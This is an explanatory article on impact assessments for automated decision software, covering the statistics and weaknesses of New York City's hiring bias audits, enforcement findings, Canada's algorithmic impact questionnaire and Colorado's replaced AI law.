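Lawyers and officials use the term "impact assessment" for both New York City's hiring audits and Canada's federal questionnaire. An employer in New York City that uses software to screen job applicants has to publish figures on how the software treats men, women and different racial groups. No authority decides whether the figures are good enough, whereas a vehicle maker has to convince an authority that its driverless cars are safe enough before it can sell them. Canada's federal government has its departments fill in a questionnaire about their decision software, and the score determines which precautions they must take.

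### Who needs a hiring audit

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer or recruitment agency may use software to screen candidates only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The law calls such software an "automated employment decision tool". The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring software.

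The law covers jobs based at an office in the city, even part-time, and remote jobs attached to such an office. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits it to software whose score or ranking is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use the same program and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, much as most providers of high-risk AI in the EU will assess their own systems.

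The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but needs no licence or approval from the city.

### Two ways to calculate an impact ratio

Some tools select applicants directly. For these, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and then

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}.$$

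If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women move forward, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

Other tools only give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scored above the median for all applicants. Few employers interview exactly half of their applicants, however, and the impact ratio can differ at other cut-offs. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same average, but the standard deviation is 10 in the first group and 8 in the second. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. An employer that interviews the top tenth of all applicants would take about 12.5 percent of the first group and 7.5 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.60. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors report differences at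 every possible cut-off.

Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data if they explain why and still publish its size and its selection or scoring rate.

A small percentage isn't always a small number, however. In one of the rule's sample audits, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. That is 2.4 percent, above the 2 percent cutoff, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for four people. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though its selection rate would be very precise.

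A tiny group can also change every other group's ratio. In the sample audit, three of the four men scored above the median, so they tied with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75 percent. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100 percent, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75.

Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio or requires a confidence interval. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on the audit results. Discrimination laws still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

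### A "statistically significant bias audit"

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists comments about small samples that the companies Holistic AI and retrain.ai made while the city was writing the rule. The final version added the 2 percent option, which *Null Compliance* links to concerns about low statistical power, but it did not add a significance test for the ratios.

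Auditors must normally use data from real applicants, but the rule lets an employer rely on an audit that uses "test data" if there isn't enough real data for "a statistically significant bias audit". The rule doesn't define that phrase. In its answers, the department said it "has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance" and left the decision to the auditor.

Taken literally, a "statistically significant" audit makes little sense, because statistical significance describes a difference between groups. If a tool treated every group alike, the auditor would usually find no significant difference however much data there was. The department probably meant an audit with enough data to detect a difference that matters. The amount needed depends heavily on the selection rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ratio of 0.8 between selection rates at the usual 5 percent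 level, an auditor needs about 390 applicants in each group if the rates are 50 and 40 percent, and about 3,200 if they are 10 and 8 percent.

### Four-fifths, or two standard deviations?

Many people compare the published ratios with the four-fifths guideline, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The guideline is not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues quote the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency in this area, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb".

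The guideline does not account for sample size. Suppose a small employer selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The ratio is 0.75, below the guideline, but selecting one more person from the smaller group would have raised it to 1.00. Even a tool that gives every applicant a 40 percent chance would select three or fewer out of ten about 38 percent of the time.

Suppose a large employer selects 4,800 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,200 of 10,000 from another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.92, well above the guideline, but a difference this large would almost never arise by chance.

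The usual test measures the gap between the selection rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_2-\hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for both groups together. The small employer's $z$ is about 0.6, and the large employer's is about 5.7. If both groups had the same chance of selection, gaps at least this big would occur more than half the time for the small employer and about once in 65 million times for the large one.

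An auditor can also calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio $R$ itself:

$$R \times \exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p_1}{n_1\hat p_1}+\frac{1-\hat p_2}{n_2\hat p_2}}\right).$$

The table shows the results of both formulas for the two employers and for two groups from another sample audit in the city's rule. In that audit, white men have the highest selection rate of any combined group, with 215 of 412 selected.

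| Group and comparison | Ratio | 95% interval | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer: 3 of 10 against 40 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.28–1.99 | 0.6 |
| Large employer: 4,800 of 10,000 against 5,200 of 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.95 | 5.7 |
| City's example: Native American women, 7 of 17 | 0.79 | 0.44–1.40 | 0.9 |
| City's example: Black men, 95 of 226 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.96 | 2.5 |

In the city's example, only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, and that could easily be due to chance. The ratio for Black men passes the guideline, but the evidence of a real difference is much stronger for them. That evidence is still weaker than it looks, because the audit compares 13 groups with white men. An auditor who allowed for all 13 comparisons would want a gap of about 2.9 standard deviations.

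Courts have often used a significance test instead of the guideline, or alongside it. The wording of the test comes from two 1977 US Supreme Court decisions. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, 79 percent of the people in a Texas county were Mexican American, but only 339 of the 870 people called for grand jury service over 11 years were. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, with a standard deviation of 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

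The Court repeated the test in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, about a Missouri district where 15 of the 405 teachers hired over two years were Black. With the city of St. Louis included in the comparison, 15.4 percent of qualified teachers were Black, and the district's hiring of Black teachers was more than six standard deviations below the expected number. Without the city, the share was 5.7 percent and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The result depended on which comparison was right, and the significance test couldn't settle that. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide.

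"Two or three" standard deviations is also a wide range for a legal threshold. Random selection produces a gap of more than two standard deviations in either direction about 5 percent of the time, and a gap of more than three about 0.3 percent of the time. A significant result shows that chance is a poor explanation, but not that the employer discriminated or that the difference is large. If the large employer had seen 100 applicants from each group and selected 48 and 52, the ratio would still be 0.92, but $z$ would be about 0.6. With the same selection rates, the gap reaches 1.96 standard deviations at about 1,200 applicants per group.

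Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The city adopted the ratio without these qualifications. A confidence interval would supply much of the missing information. For the large employer, the interval of 0.90 to 0.95 shows that the difference is real but fairly modest, while the small employer's interval shows that its data are inconclusive.

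### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since they may not use such tools or may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The title refers to the problem that outsiders can't count the employers that fail to comply, only those that do.

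Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were unfavourable (below 0.8). Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are more compatible than they seem because a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one. Chance alone can also produce low ratios in small groups. If 14 groups of 50 people all had the same true selection rate of 50 percent, the lowest group's ratio would typically be about 0.6.

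Neither study can show how hiring software performs in general, because employers largely choose what the public sees. In interviews cited in *Null Compliance*, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below four-fifths, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have good reason to withhold a poor result. The city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a low ratio would help the person suing. Favourable results are weak evidence if unfavourable ones can stay hidden, as with the developer who ran twenty series of X-ray tests and published the best.

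Missing data is just as serious a problem. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city doesn't let auditors guess. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked this information for some applicants. They worked out how far it could change a group's selection rate. If $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants were selected, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the true rate must lie between

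$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

The limits assume that every unknown applicant belongs to the group and that the tool either rejected them all (the lower limit) or selected them all (the upper limit). The city's example has 250 unknown applicants. The published ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but if the other groups' rates stay the same, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. For women, a much larger group, the range is 0.81 to 1.17. In the real audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the lower-limit assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. A confidence interval would not reflect this uncertainty, because it covers only sampling error.

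Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide or even reverse a difference. In this invented example, both employers favour group A:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75, for group B |
| Second employer | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75, for group B |
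| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | 0.72, for group A |

The combined audit appears to show bias against group A because most of group B applied to the employer that selects a higher share of its applicants. A reader who saw only the combined figures would draw the wrong conclusion about both employers.

About 16 percent of the audit reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had nothing to do with the tool. In other reports, the published selection rate didn't match the numbers in the same table. The city's own example has a similar mistake, giving Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50 percent overall, but 44 percent for Hispanic men and 43 percent for Hispanic women.

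New York's law has no pass mark, but news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", and one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias. One auditor declared, on its own judgment, that tools had "passed", even when most applicants' details were missing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime.

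### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

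*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the city checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17. If all 17 were real, the city's reviews caught about 6 percent of them. The city relied on complaints to find violations. The state's auditors made 12 test calls to see how it handled complaints, and only three reached the right place. Twelve calls is a small sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of calls the city routes correctly is 5 to 57 percent, and even the upper end is little more than half.

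DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale told businesses in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, with more staff and money under a new commissioner. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it wouldn't make the ratios in them more informative.

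### How Canada's questionnaire produces a percentage

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The results are published on government websites, so the public doesn't have to search hundreds of employers' pages, as in New York.

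The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire made up of risk questions and mitigation questions. The risk questions cover topics such as the people affected, the type of decision, the source of the data and how hard the algorithm is to explain. Riskier answers earn more points. The mitigation questions cover precautions, such as consulting people outside the project and planning tests for bias. The raw score is the project's risk points as a share of those available. If the project earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 percent of the raw score.

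The final percentage puts the project in one of four impact levels, which are meant to reflect how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed.

| Score | Level | Expected effects | Outside review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Reversible and brief | None required | Software may decide alone |
| 26–50% | II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide alone |
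| 51–75% | III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person must decide |
| 76–100% | IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person must decide |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists eligible reviewers, including academics, researchers from civil society groups, staff of other government bodies and outside contractors. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The guide also recommends including people from affected groups in consultations at levels II to IV.

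At every impact level, departments have to check their data for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards, but the directive sets no sample size, error rate or confidence level. A department could test a program on 50 files, find no errors and meet the requirement, although the true error rate might be almost 6 percent. A good reviewer would notice this, but level I projects don't require a reviewer. Reviewers should also check that the test includes enough people from each group, which was the gap in the prison service's evidence in *Ewert*.

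### Scoring a project

In a simplified, hypothetical example, the questionnaire has a maximum of 200 risk points and 50 mitigation points. A program that decides which benefit claims need a closer look gets 110 risk points, so its raw score is 55 percent.

| Mitigation points | Share of maximum | Deduction | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 of 50 | 78% | None | 55% | III |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 15% of the raw score | 47% | II |

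A single mitigation point, perhaps for one more planned consultation, moves the program from level III, where a person has to make the final decision on each claim, to level II, where the software may decide alone. The extra consultation may well be useful, but it seems unlikely to be a substitute for a human decision on every claim.

The department answers the questions itself, and two careful officials could easily answer some of them differently. Suppose many officials scored the same project, and their scores averaged 53 percent and typically differed from that average by 4 points. About a quarter of them would score it at 50 percent or below, which would place it in level II. The directive makes no allowance for this variation. In *Hall v. Florida*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court required states to take the error in an IQ score into account near the cut-off.

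### Why 55 percent is not a chance of harm

A score of 55 percent means the program received 55 percent of the available risk points. It doesn't mean that 55 percent of decisions will be wrong, that 55 percent of claimants will suffer harm, or that serious harm has a 55 percent chance of happening. Officials set the points for each answer without basing them on records of what went wrong with earlier systems. If the government added ten questions on which the program received no points, its percentage would fall without the program becoming any safer.

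The score also combines how likely a mistake is with how bad it would be. Suppose one program delays one benefit payment in ten by a day, and another wrongly rejects one refugee claim in 10,000. The benefits program makes mistakes a thousand times as often, but the refugee program should have the higher score, because a wrongly rejected refugee may be sent back to danger. A department that read the scores as error rates would wrongly conclude that the refugee program makes mistakes more often.

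A project with a score of 60 percent isn't necessarily twice as risky as one with 30 percent. At most, the score ranks projects, as a COMPAS score ranks defendants. To test the ranking, the government could compare each system's impact level with how often courts or officials later reverse its decisions and how much harm its mistakes cause.

The percentage works reasonably well for deciding how much care a project needs. As with the safety classes for medical device software, that decision doesn't require a probability of harm, and the questionnaire doesn't supply one. According to the Government of Canada, only a new assessment with updated information can change the level, so precautions taken after the first assessment don't change it on their own. A department that reduces its program's error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent might therefore see no change in its score.

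### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado planned to require impact assessments from private companies as well. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of high-risk AI systems, and companies using them, to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies that followed steps set out in the law, such as assessing their systems every year, would have had a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. So reasonable care depended on following procedures, not on reaching a particular impact ratio. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), drops both the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Companies will instead have to tell people about automated decisions and explain them. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New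 Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. As of December 2026, the new law is not in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. Reasonable care could still matter in lawsuits, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects companies to rely on recognised AI governance standards to demonstrate it.
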